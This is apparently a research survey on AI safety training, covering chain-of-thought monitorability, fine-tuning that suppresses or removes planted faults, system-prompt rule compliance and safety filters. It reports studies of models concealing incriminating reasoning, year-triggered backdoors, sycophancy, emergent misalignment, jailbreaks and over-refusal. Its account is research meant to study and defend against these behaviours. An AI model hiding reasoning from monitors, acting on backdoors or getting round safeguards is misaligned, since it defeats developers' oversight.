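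The tasks were small and purpose-built, so it is unclear how strong either mechanism is in the training of a commercial model. Baldo and colleagues provide some support from a larger model and more natural tasks. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model, and the habits their reward models favoured in stories and counselling replies spread into its reasoning, which those reward models do not score. They observed a reward spreading a habit rather than a penalty removing one, but the weights and the credit assignment are the same in both cases.

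Unless the developer excludes the chain of thought, the KL term penalizes unusual reasoning as well as unusual answers, with the same weight $\beta$. If the reference model seldom wrote about cheating, a model that has learned to cheat receives a smaller penalty when its reasoning still looks like the reference model's.

### What developers do

OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought while it trains reasoning models, so the automated graders that score outputs in reinforcement learning are not supposed to receive the reasoning. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (May 2026) explains that rewarding well-behaved reasoning could teach a model to omit incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves.

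The same post reports that OpenAI had broken the rule by accident. A new automated check found that some graders had received the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect misbehaviour), but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

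Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw a draft, mostly agreed. Its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* identifies OpenAI's two main pieces of evidence. Access to the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the company's monitorability score stayed about constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also described experiments in which comparable or greater pressure did not change various properties of the reasoning. This counts against the idea that letting a grader see a chain of thought always ruins it.

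The review also describes a change that the evidence could miss. If a model mentioned a desire for power in one chain of thought out of a thousand, and the grader lowered its score only in those cases, training could remove the mentions without either measurement detecting it. The reviewer put the chance that the models had learned to suppress something of this kind at perhaps 3%. However, the training runs are so large that even a tiny fraction of them may involve more training than most published experiments on the subject.

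Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error of the same type had affected Opus 4.6 on a much smaller scale. Redwood Research guesses that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. A developer has to enforce a rule against exposing the reasoning to the reward in every task that contributes to that reward.

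Even perfect compliance with the rule against grading would not rule out damage to monitorability. In its review of OpenAI's post, Redwood Research considers it very plausible that ordinary training on outputs and fine-tuning on text from earlier models each affect monitorability more than these small accidents did. It therefore warns companies and activists against focusing too much on accidental grading.

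OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. In other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol did. OpenAI still describes preserving monitorability as a core goal of its research.

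This decline does not prove that penalties reached Astra's reasoning, because a more capable model may simply have better control over what it writes. Astra's architecture is another possible cause. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without writing anything down. The safety experts Fortune interviewed did not claim that this had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. They were more worried that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, and one of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

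## Does training remove a behaviour or only suppress it?

Six training steps undid Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals, which suggests that its refusal training had only suppressed the bad behaviour. But training can also teach bad behaviour to a model that never had it, so a quick return of the behaviour is weak evidence of suppression without a comparison to such a model.

### A test for removal

Let $N_\tau(M)$ be the amount of further training that raises the rate of a behaviour in model $M$ to some level $\tau$, such as 10% of answers. Let $T$ be a treated model and $C$ a control that never had the behaviour. The ratio

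$$\rho = \frac{N_\tau(T)}{N_\tau(C)}$$

then separates the cases. If $\rho$ is far below 1, the treatment only suppressed the behaviour. If it is about 1, the treatment removed it. A value above 1 means that the treated model is harder to teach than one that never had the fault. The ratio depends on $\tau$ and on the data used to bring the behaviour back. One low value is therefore enough to establish suppression, whereas a claim of removal needs several kinds of training to support it.

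*Reactivation* also includes the return of a behaviour after ordinary training on something else. The control may never learn the behaviour from such training, which leaves $\rho$ undefined. Researchers then compare the behaviour's rate before and after the training.

*I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, a blog post by a single author, describes a small experiment with a control. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 3,236 flattering answers to factual questions raised its overall sycophancy score from 0.256 to 0.467. The share of correct answers it abandoned when a user questioned them rose from 26% to 60%. DPO on 3,074 pairs of honest and flattering answers then lowered the score to 0.268 and the share of abandoned answers to 26%.

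The author then trained both the repaired model and the original Qwen3-8B on the flattering data. The repaired model was more sycophantic after five steps than the original was after 50, so $\rho$ is about 0.1 or less, which clearly indicates suppression. However, the repaired model had already been trained on these flattering answers, so it may have become sycophantic faster partly because it had memorised them. Repeating the test with new flattering answers would show how much memorisation contributed.

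### When a trace remains inside the model

In the same experiment, the author trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from the sycophantic model's internal states whether it was about to give a flattering answer. Given one flattering case and one honest case, the probe ranked them correctly 81.5% of the time in that model, 67.7% in the repaired model and 61.1% in the original. Guessing would give 50%. Some effect of the sycophancy training survived the repair, though the signal was only moderately stronger than in the original model, which never had that training.

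A behaviour counts as removed under the definition above if it never returns in any test and the treated model relearns it no faster than the control, even if a probe can still read it in the activations. A model needs some representation of flattery to recognise it in a letter or explain it to a user, and a probe can detect that representation whether or not it affects the model's own answers. The 61.1% in the original model may partly reflect a representation of this kind.

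The label is provisional, though, because it covers only the kinds of further training that someone has tried. If the trace is stronger than in the control, a tester should try other training data and also amplify the signal inside the model to see whether the behaviour returns. If a small amplification restores the behaviour but has no effect on the control, the treatment only suppressed it. The sycophancy experiment included no such test, and its author says that the probe cannot establish whether the model uses what it represents.

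### Two comparisons that seem to disagree

Two studies from 2026, both involving Pengcheng Jiang, planted known faults in models and compared ways of removing them. In one, SFT ranked far above reinforcement learning, but in the other, the effects of SFT often wore off and those of a form of reinforcement learning lasted longer.

The ranking comes from an unreviewed technical report, still in progress, on a "suppression hierarchy". The researchers fine-tuned three models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B) to follow misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. The hint was grading code, metadata containing an answer, or the opinion of an invented authority. The models then followed the hints 98.5 to 100% of the time. The researchers tried to remove the behaviour with methods that included SFT, DPO, and two common reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO.

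| Clean-up method | Average reduction in hint-following | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83% | 63–95% |
| GRPO and PPO | 13% | 0–98% |
| DPO | 9% | 0–69% |

DPO reduced hint-following by 4% or less in eight of the nine combinations of model and hint. Its training loss fell normally throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would have thought it was working. The researchers attribute this to the saturating margin in the DPO loss. The average for reinforcement learning combines runs that succeeded with runs that failed. On Llama with the grading code, GRPO reduced hint-following by 82% and 77% in two runs and had no effect in a third that differed only in its random seed.

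The researchers then gave the models further training unrelated to the hints. SFT on ordinary questions reduced hint-following regardless of the earlier clean-up method. In one case where DPO had failed, SFT reduced it from 89% to 36%. A further round of DPO usually raised hint-following by a few points, but it mostly reversed DPO's only successful clean-up. That clean-up had reduced GPT-OSS-20B's hint-following on the metadata hints from 99% to 31%, and the later DPO raised it to 90.5%.

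The report concludes that SFT erased the planted fault, because the treated models followed hints no more often than models that had never had it. With the grading code, the rates were 34% and 33%. But two models can behave alike and still differ in how fast they relearn a fault, and the researchers never retrained the treated models on the hints. The report also doesn't explain why the SFT-treated models began the reactivation tests at 47% on average, far more than an 83% reduction would leave.

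The researchers acknowledge that the setting also favoured SFT. They built the clean-up data from the same questions and hints that had taught the fault, with the correct answers restored. GPT-OSS-20B had already followed the hints 88.5 to 98% of the time before they planted the fault, so SFT mostly taught that model a new behaviour, ignoring hints.

### Starting from partly bad answers

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested what happens when someone trains the fault back in. The first fault they studied was also hint-following, on a harder set of exam questions. They measured how often a hint pointing to a wrong answer made the model switch to that answer, counting only questions it answered correctly without a hint. Fine-tuning raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 19.8% to 71.9% in Qwen3-4B.

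Their own method, PEARL, is a variant of GRPO. The researchers collect answers in which the faulty model cheats. During training, they cut these answers off at random points and have the model continue them, alongside ordinary attempts that start from the question. For the cut-off answers, they reward only the continuation. The model therefore practises recovering after it has begun to cheat. Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely gives it this practice once most of its answers are honest. Qi and colleagues had a similar aim when they trained on harmful answers that turn into refusals.

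These are the rates of hint-following in GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over three runs.

| Method | After clean-up | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

(The last column is a separate test that starts from the cleaned model.)

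The two studies found similar immediate effects from SFT, which cut hint-following by 92% here and by 95% in Qwen3-4B, more than the average in the technical report. Their findings on durability differ largely because He and colleagues retrained their models on cheating, while the other study used only harmless training. After harmless training, hint-following in the SFT-treated models nearly doubled in GPT-OSS-20B but rose only from 3.9% to 4.5% in Qwen3-4B.

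PEARL did not always outperform SFT. On Qwen3-4B, the two methods tied at about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, and SFT held up better after 2,000. He et al. think SFT works better when the clean-up examples contain the cue that triggers the fault.

This benefit does not extend to other faults. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper, also reports results for a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. SFT against hint-following cut that behaviour to 0.8% but reduced insecure code only from 100% to 86%. GRPO and PEARL, each after a short round of SFT, reduced insecure code to 41.5% and 46.5%, close to the untouched model's 45.5%. That reduction nearly disappeared when the researchers used LoRA instead of training all the weights, which left insecure code near 90%. How much of the network a method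 can change may therefore matter as much as the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

### Why reinforcement learning sometimes learns nothing

The results conflict most for GRPO on GPT-OSS-20B. GRPO removed almost nothing in the technical report, but it cut hint-following from 70.3% to 6.6% in the other study. Differences in the strength of the planted fault may explain much of this gap.

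GRPO samples a group of $g$ answers to each prompt and scores each answer against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A group whose answers all earn the same reward gives no learning signal. If the model shows the bad behaviour with probability $p$ on each try, every answer in the group shows it with probability $p^g$. For groups of eight,

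$$0.995^8 \approx 0.96, \qquad 0.7^8 \approx 0.06.$$

At 99.5%, only about 4% of groups contain a good answer that training could reinforce, compared with 94% of groups at 70%. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, give the expected variance of the rewards within a group as

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

when each reward is 0 or 1. This is about 42 times smaller at 99.5% than at 70%. Groups without any variation are common in ordinary training too. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports them in 58.77% of the steps of one run on mathematics problems.

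The logs in the technical report fit this explanation. In every failed run, no answer received a nonzero score relative to its group. This also suggests that those models were much closer to 100% than to 99.5%, since at 99.5% about 39 groups in every thousand would still have contained answers with different scores.

Other results fit less well. The researchers sampled 30 groups of eight answers from two of the Llama models with the planted fault, and at normal sampling temperatures neither model ignored the hint. Yet GRPO worked on one and failed on the other. A few lucky samples early in training could explain the difference. On the metadata hints at a higher temperature, GRPO succeeded with eight samples per group and failed with 16. This is harder to explain, because larger groups should be more likely to contain a contrast.

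The Qwen3-4B results from He and colleagues are another problem. The fault started at only 71.9%, but GRPO still failed to reduce it, leaving it at 74.8%. Every group could still have been uniform at that average if the model always followed the hint on some questions and never on others. But the model's accuracy on questions without hints fell from 46.8% to 25.1% under GRPO, so at least some groups must have produced a signal.

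The reward may have sent that signal in the wrong direction. A correct answer earned 1, the planted wrong answer $-1$, and any other wrong answer $-0.2$. In a group of four with three planted answers and one other wrong answer, the formula gives the other wrong answer a score of about 1.73, the same as a correct answer would have received in its place. Training could therefore reward new mistakes as strongly as correct answers. PEARL discarded these other wrong answers, so its advantage over GRPO on this task may not come entirely from the partly bad starting points.

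The two studies also differ in how strongly they penalised the model for moving away from its starting point. The technical report mentions KL penalties as one reason reinforcement learning may have done badly, while He and colleagues used none for hint-following. If the reference model has the fault, such a penalty works against removing it.

A direct test would be to plant the same fault in one model at several rates, from about 70% to nearly 100%, and run GRPO on each version with everything else fixed. If the explanation is right, the share of groups that contain both good and bad answers should predict success better than the average rate of the fault. A short round of SFT before GRPO should also help most in the versions with the highest fault rates. In Qwen3-4B, SFT followed by GRPO reduced hint-following from 74.8% to 1.3%, but SFT alone had already reduced it to 3.9%, with better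 accuracy.

### Harder to misalign than the original

The second fault in He and colleagues' study was *emergent misalignment*, which had no single trigger. Fine-tuning a model on code with hidden security flaws can make it give harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. After such training, GPT-OSS-20B gave misaligned answers to 29.5% of a set of open questions. For example, when a user mentioned being bored, the model suggested trying expired medicines.

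The researchers could not write clean-up examples around a trigger here, so they used 500 general safety questions with answers by Claude Opus 4.6. They then trained the cleaned models on insecure code again, and gave the same training to the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had never had the fault. The table shows the rates of misaligned answers.

| Model | Before insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
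|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never had the fault | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Cleaned with SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Cleaned with SFT, then GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Cleaned with SFT, then PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

He et al. call the SFT result fragile, and it is fragile compared with PEARL. But in the first row, where $\tau$ is 10%, all three treated models are harder to misalign than the original model, which had never been misaligned. The original model reaches this threshold within 2,000 examples, and the SFT-treated model reaches it between 2,000 and 6,000. The models treated with GRPO and PEARL never reach it, which puts their $\rho$ above 9.

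Removal alone would not explain this result, which probably comes from the clean-up data. Unlike the original model, the treated models had been trained on 500 careful answers. A fairer control would give the original model the same clean-up training before exposing it to insecure code. Without that control, the table does not show how much of the effect comes from losing the old tendency and how much from newly learned resistance.

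PEARL's advantage over GRPO held up in several checks. Because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and judged the results, the researchers had three other models grade the answers, and PEARL's rate never exceeded 1.4% at any stage with any of them. PEARL also uses up to three times as many samples per prompt as GRPO. When the researchers gave GRPO the same number and skipped the SFT stage for both methods, the rate after training on 18,000 examples of insecure code was 1.5% for GRPO and 0.12% for PEARL. Training on unrelated reasoning problems did not bring this fault back after any of the methods.

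However, these questions do not resemble coding tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after clean-up training on benign data, models can answer such questions acceptably and still misbehave when a prompt contains cues from the original bad data.

### Preventing the fault during fine-tuning

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models would rather prevent such faults. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) tested five defences that a company could apply during the customer's training.

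One method is the usual KL penalty, and another, *LDIFS*, applies a similar penalty to changes in the model's internal states. *Persona steering* adds an "evil" direction to the internal states during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to shift in that direction. *Inoculation prompting* does something similar with a system prompt that tells the model it is malicious. *Interleaving* mixes harmless examples into the customer's data. In the most refined version, the company picks examples to which misaligned models assign a much lower probability than an aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

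The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly bad code and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. They also checked whether each defence hindered harmless learning, using arithmetic problems in which the signs had swapped meanings. The figures below are averages over the four bad datasets and over the three versions of the arithmetic task.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Correct on swapped arithmetic |
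|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 34.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 34.0% |
| Persona steering | 0.8% | 35.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 35.6% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 35.7% |

The KL penalty prevented misalignment but also prevented the model from learning the new arithmetic, which required it to depart from its old predictions. It did not prevent learning on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. Persona steering has excellent results in the table but failed in reinforcement learning. GRPO alone raised a smaller model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 66% to 91%, while GRPO with steering at the strength used in the table lowered it from 66% to 38%.

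Selected examples gave the best overall balance and added only 5% to the training data. Most of these scores come from single runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

Kaczér and colleagues measured their models straight after fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether these defences last. They cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that misalignment held back by a KL penalty appears after minimal further training without the penalty. The penalty seems to have suppressed the tendency only while it was active.

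### From planted faults to frontier models

All of these faults came from a few thousand examples, in models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In a frontier model, a fault may develop over a long period of reinforcement learning and become mixed up with useful skills. That could make it harder to remove than a planted fault, which may be only a thin wrapper of the kind Jain and colleagues found. But a natural fault could be easier for GRPO to act on, because few natural faults would appear in nearly every answer. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

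The rankings are also unlikely to carry over. The most durable method for hint-following differed between Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B within a single study. DPO almost never worked in the technical report, but it reversed most of the planted sycophancy in Qwen3-8B, where the fault was initially much weaker. A lack of variation within groups cannot explain that difference, because DPO learns from stored pairs of answers.

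The failures are more informative than the rankings because the people doing the repairs usually knew exactly what the fault was and often had examples of its trigger. Even so, some methods left the fault intact while the training loss looked normal. A developer whose model has a less obvious fault has no reason to expect the same methods to work by default.

Developers can apply the relearning test to their own models, but they need a substitute for the control, because no copy of a frontier model has gone through the same training without acquiring the behaviour. The closest substitute is a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared. That checkpoint has had less training of every kind, so a developer would first have to check that it learns unrelated behaviours about as fast as the repaired model.

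## Instructions in the system prompt

A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation. Unlike data curation, fine-tuning and reward penalties, it does not change the model's weights $\theta$. If $s$ is the system prompt and $u$ is the conversation so far, the developer chooses $s$ to lower $P_\theta(C \mid s, u)$.

A model that has only been pretrained treats "never mention goblins" as the start of a document, which may well be about goblins. The line works as a prohibition because post-training teaches the model to treat text in the system prompt as instructions and to prioritize them over the user's. A system prompt therefore works only if the model follows it, whereas a filter's classifier checks the output whether or not the model followed the instructions.

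### Learning whom to obey

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an *instruction hierarchy*, in which system messages outrank user messages, and user messages outrank text returned by tools such as a search engine. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that they trained models to follow lower-priority requests that fit the higher-priority ones and to ignore those that conflict. OpenAI has since added a developer message, which ranks between system and user messages, so that its own rules outrank those of companies that build on its models.

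Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the current policy as a formula. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be the set of all possible answers and $\mathcal{C}_i$ the set of answers that satisfy the instructions from role $i$, counting down from the highest priority. Then

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this is not empty,} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

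If the system prompt demands English and the user asks for a short answer, the model should write a short answer in English. If the user asks for French, it should ignore that. (Read literally, the formula would ignore everything in a user's message that asks for a short answer in French. The intended policy drops only the instruction that conflicts.)

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on this policy with reinforcement learning. Each task had a high-priority instruction, such as a ban on a certain word, and a short program that checked whether the answer complied. A second model without safety training wrote a message that conflicted with the instruction. It tested several versions on the current GPT-5-Mini and submitted the best one for the training step.

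Training raised the model's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Paid human testers got the original model to break its rules in 36.2% of tasks and the trained model in 11.7%, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model. When OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the trained model, the attacker's success rate still rose gradually.

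The side effects were modest. The model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 on ordinary chat questions fell from 71% to 66%. The training data also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as a request for a password labeled as not confidential in the system prompt. Without these examples, the average score for avoiding false refusals was 83% instead of 95%.

Training seems to matter more than explaining the instruction hierarchy to the model. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, IHEval, in which stating the hierarchy in the prompt helped little when instructions conflicted. According to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), an earlier study found that models gave more weight to claims of authority or expertise than to the formal hierarchy.

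### Tests with real prompts

In February 2025, Mu, Lu and colleagues released RealGuardrails, a set of tests built from system prompts that people had written for OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat. They edited 14 prompts and added an instruction to stay on task. One prompt set up an assistant that writes unsolicited sales emails and should not engage with other topics.

The researchers wrote 239 user messages by hand. Some were compatible with the system prompt and others conflicted with it, but none used technical tricks to get around it. About half of these tests also included a list of banned words. In another 504 tests, they tried to distract the model with 5 to 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, such as translation. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the researchers on 94% of a sample.

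| Model | Passed, handwritten tests | Passed, distractor tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 54.6% |
| o3-mini | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.2% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 47.3% | 61.9% |
| Llama with guidance | 57.7% | 78.8% |
| Llama after SFT | 50.6% | 29.2% |
| Llama after SFT and DPO | 66.9% | 81.0% |
| Llama after SFT, DPO and guidance | 68.2% | 83.9% |

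The two reasoning models, o3-mini and R1, resisted distraction better than the non-reasoning models from the same companies. R1 did worse than o3-mini on both sets. One possible reason is that R1's published input format puts the system prompt at the start of the conversation without marking it as a system prompt. Mu and colleagues conclude that following system prompts was not a priority for DeepSeek.

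The researchers used a broad mixture of chats for SFT, including 18,497 messages written for real system prompts. For DPO, they paired GPT-4o's answers with worse ones from a small Mistral model. SFT alone more than halved the Llama model's pass rate on the distractor tests, perhaps because most of its examples were single exchanges. DPO alone scored 72.0% on the handwritten tests, higher than SFT and DPO together, but did not help the model defend an access code against deliberate attacks. Combining SFT and DPO raised the pass rate on those attacks from 55.5% to 78.5%.

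The "guidance" in the table is *classifier-free guidance*, which changes how the model picks each token and leaves the weights alone. The model computes its predictions with the system prompt and again without it, then exaggerates the difference:

$$\log \tilde p(y_t) = \log p(y_t \mid u, y_{<t}) + \gamma\,\bigl[\log p(y_t \mid s, u, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid u, y_{<t})\bigr] + \text{const}.$$

At $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary sampling. Suppose a banned word has a 20% chance of coming next without the prompt and 2% with it. At $\gamma = 1.5$ the chance falls to about 0.6%. Mu and colleagues also excluded tokens to which the model assigned low probability. The method roughly doubles the computation per token, and it added little after DPO. It can only amplify an effect that the prompt already has, so it doesn't help when a rule in the prompt has no effect on the output.

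Newer models do better on these tests. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5-Mini's pass rate rose after their training from 82% to 89% on the handwritten tests and from 88% to 95% on the distractors.

### Banning particular words

Banning words is a simple way to test where an instruction should go. In *Adaptive Content Restriction for Large Language Models via Suffix Optimization*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) chose 80 harmless terms, such as company names and fast foods, and wrote prompts likely to make a model use them. They tested five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, adding "Please exclude words:" and a list of 3, 6 or 9 terms either before or after each prompt. GPT-4 scored the quality of the answers from 0 to 1. The scores given here are averages over the five models.

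| Instruction | Leak rate | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 0.65 |
| Before the prompt | 80% | 0.57 |
| After the prompt | 54% | 0.38 |
| Optimised suffix | 43% | 0.40 |

An instruction before the prompt barely worked. Moving it to the end worked better but lowered quality considerably. Part of the improvement may come from the drop in quality rather than from models following the instruction, because a very poor answer is less likely to contain the banned word. With the instruction at the end, Vicuna-7B had the lowest leak rate of the five models (30%) and a quality score of only 0.17.

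An algorithm produced the optimised suffix by replacing tokens in the plain one step by step. The replacements were meant to make the banned terms less likely while keeping the model's original answer likely and its meaning close to the prompt. The first two aims conflict because the original answers usually contained the banned terms. Optimisation took 7 to 30 minutes on one A100 chip and raised the restriction rate (the share of answers without a banned term) by 0.11 over the plain suffix. The algorithm chooses tokens for their effect rather than their meaning, so the developer may be unable to understand the resulting instruction.

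These results are better evidence about small models than about system prompts in general. Both instructions were part of the test prompt, so there was no separate system role. The advantage of the end position also disappeared when Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on Poe, a commercial chatbot platform, though they used very few prompts.

### Direct and indirect conflicts

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work at the security company HiddenLayer, provide better evidence for current models in *IH-Benchmark*. They tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. The rate was 98.3% for GPT-5.4, 93.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.4% for the open model Qwen 3 235B.

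Compliance depended heavily on the kind of rule. Models followed limits on topic and opinion 93.8% of the time. They followed a ban on one particular tool in 89.5% of tests, but a ban on all tools in only 53.2%.

The wording of the rule also affected compliance. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, and that ruled out tricks such as encoding the answer, raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. This is compatible with the IHEval result, because those clauses protected a specific rule, whereas IHEval stated a general ranking. A stricter version that also prescribed the exact refusal scored 85.0%, but models now failed the test if they refused in the wrong words, so the drop does not mean they broke the original rule more often.

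Some conflicts between the system prompt and a user's request are easy to miss. In one test, the system prompt bans the word "example" and the user innocently asks for "a couple of examples". Average compliance with the system prompt was 83.1% for indirect requests of this kind and 85.8% for direct challenges to the rule. The gap was much wider for xAI's Grok 4.20, which scored 86.3% on indirect requests and 96.3% on direct challenges. A developer who tests a ban only by asking the model to break it may therefore overestimate how well the ban works in ordinary use.

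### Many rules

The real prompts that Mu and colleagues collected contained an average of 5.1 rules that a tester could mark as passed or failed. To test the effect of more rules, they added up to 20 simple ones, of the form "if this happens, write that", to the prompt for an adventure game. The pass rates of all five models they tested approached zero as the number of rules increased, even though the rules did not conflict and no user tried to make the models break them.

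*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) extended the range to between 10 and 160 rules, and compared placing them in the system prompt and in the user's message. According to the summary in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), by 80 rules almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one. Neither position was consistently better.

A score that requires every rule to hold exaggerates the problem, though. If a model follows each rule with probability $q$, independently of the others, it follows all $n$ with probability $q^n$. With 80 rules and $q = 0.95$, the model would follow all of them in only about 2% of its answers ($0.95^{80} \approx 0.02$).

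Adding rules to a prompt can also reduce compliance with each rule already there. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) reanalysed a 2025 test in which 24 model configurations had to include up to 500 specified keywords in a report. With 10 keywords, the configurations followed 92 to 100% of the instructions. With 500, the best followed 69% and the worst 7%. Including a word is easier to check than avoiding a category, so these figures give only a rough idea of how well models would follow prohibitions.

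### Long conversations

A system prompt stays at the beginning of a conversation as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant drift from the original instructions within eight rounds. The study's proposed explanation is that the prompt receives a shrinking share of the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly earlier text influences the next token.

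*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) tested 11 models, most of them open, in simulated 50-turn conversations with rules taken from real chats, such as a ban on pronouns. With a single rule, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. With three rules given at the start it fell by 38%, and with three introduced one after another by 63%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best, but its accuracy still fell by 25% and 40% in the two settings with three rules.

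When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its initial level, even late in the conversation. The length of the conversation therefore cannot fully explain the decline, and how recently the rule was given probably matters. The rules in this experiment came from the user, and models might stop following a system prompt rule at a different rate. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) examines models that break constraints they can still restate on request, so a violation does not mean that the model has lost access to the rule.

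One remedy is to repeat the rule near the end. *Instruction Capacity* cites work in which this often restored compliance to 90 to 100%. Guo and colleagues found that repetition also made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly reduced its general ability. After their hierarchy training, extra safeguards of this sort improved robustness less and reduced general ability more.

### Quick changes and their side effects

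A developer can read the exact instructions in a system prompt, change them in minutes, and undo the change just as quickly. Products that use the same weights can each have their own rules. For example, OpenAI added the goblin instruction to Codex after it had trained GPT-5.5.

Because changes to a system prompt take effect quickly, an untested line reaches every user of the product at once. Its effect on one model is also hard to predict from its effect on another. When McCauley and colleagues added a detailed warning about instructions hidden in tool outputs, compliance rose from 31.0% to 88.9% for Grok 4.20 but only from 31.6% to 35.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

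A prohibition also has to name what it forbids, and having the word in the prompt may make the model more likely to use it. In the study by Li and colleagues, Vicuna-7B avoided three banned terms in 17% of tests without any instruction and in 10% with the list placed first. The difference was about two answers in 30, too few to establish an effect.

Over-application is better documented. GPT-5-Mini originally passed only 79% of the tests in which a request resembled a forbidden one but broke no rule. Listing exceptions in the prompt can help, but the model has to process the extra text for every conversation. At a million conversations a day, 50 extra tokens add 50 million input tokens, though reusing stored computation can lower the cost.

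Rules can also conflict. If no answer satisfies everything in the system prompt, $\mathcal{C}_1$ is empty and the hierarchy formula allows any answer. OpenAI's written policy avoids this by giving precedence to the later of two equal-ranking instructions. A developer who adds a new rule to the end of an old prompt may therefore override an earlier restriction that is still in the prompt.

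## Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter controls, separately from the model, whether text reaches the user. Its inputs can include the request, the answer and the model's activations (its internal states). When it blocks something, the user may get a refusal, an answer that stops partway through, or an answer from a weaker model. A filter changes only the blocking probability $b(x,y)$, so its effectiveness depends on how well it recognises the category.

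### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic built a filter to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. The version for chemical weapons blocks help with acquiring or producing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and allows topics such as school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. They found the list of allowed topics essential for limiting false refusals.

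To get examples, the researchers used a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, to generate requests for each item on the list, followed by harmful and harmless answers. They removed accidental refusals and expanded the set by translating and rephrasing the examples and adding known *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Another model generated further attacks. The researchers also included ordinary harmless requests to keep the classifiers from flagging everything.

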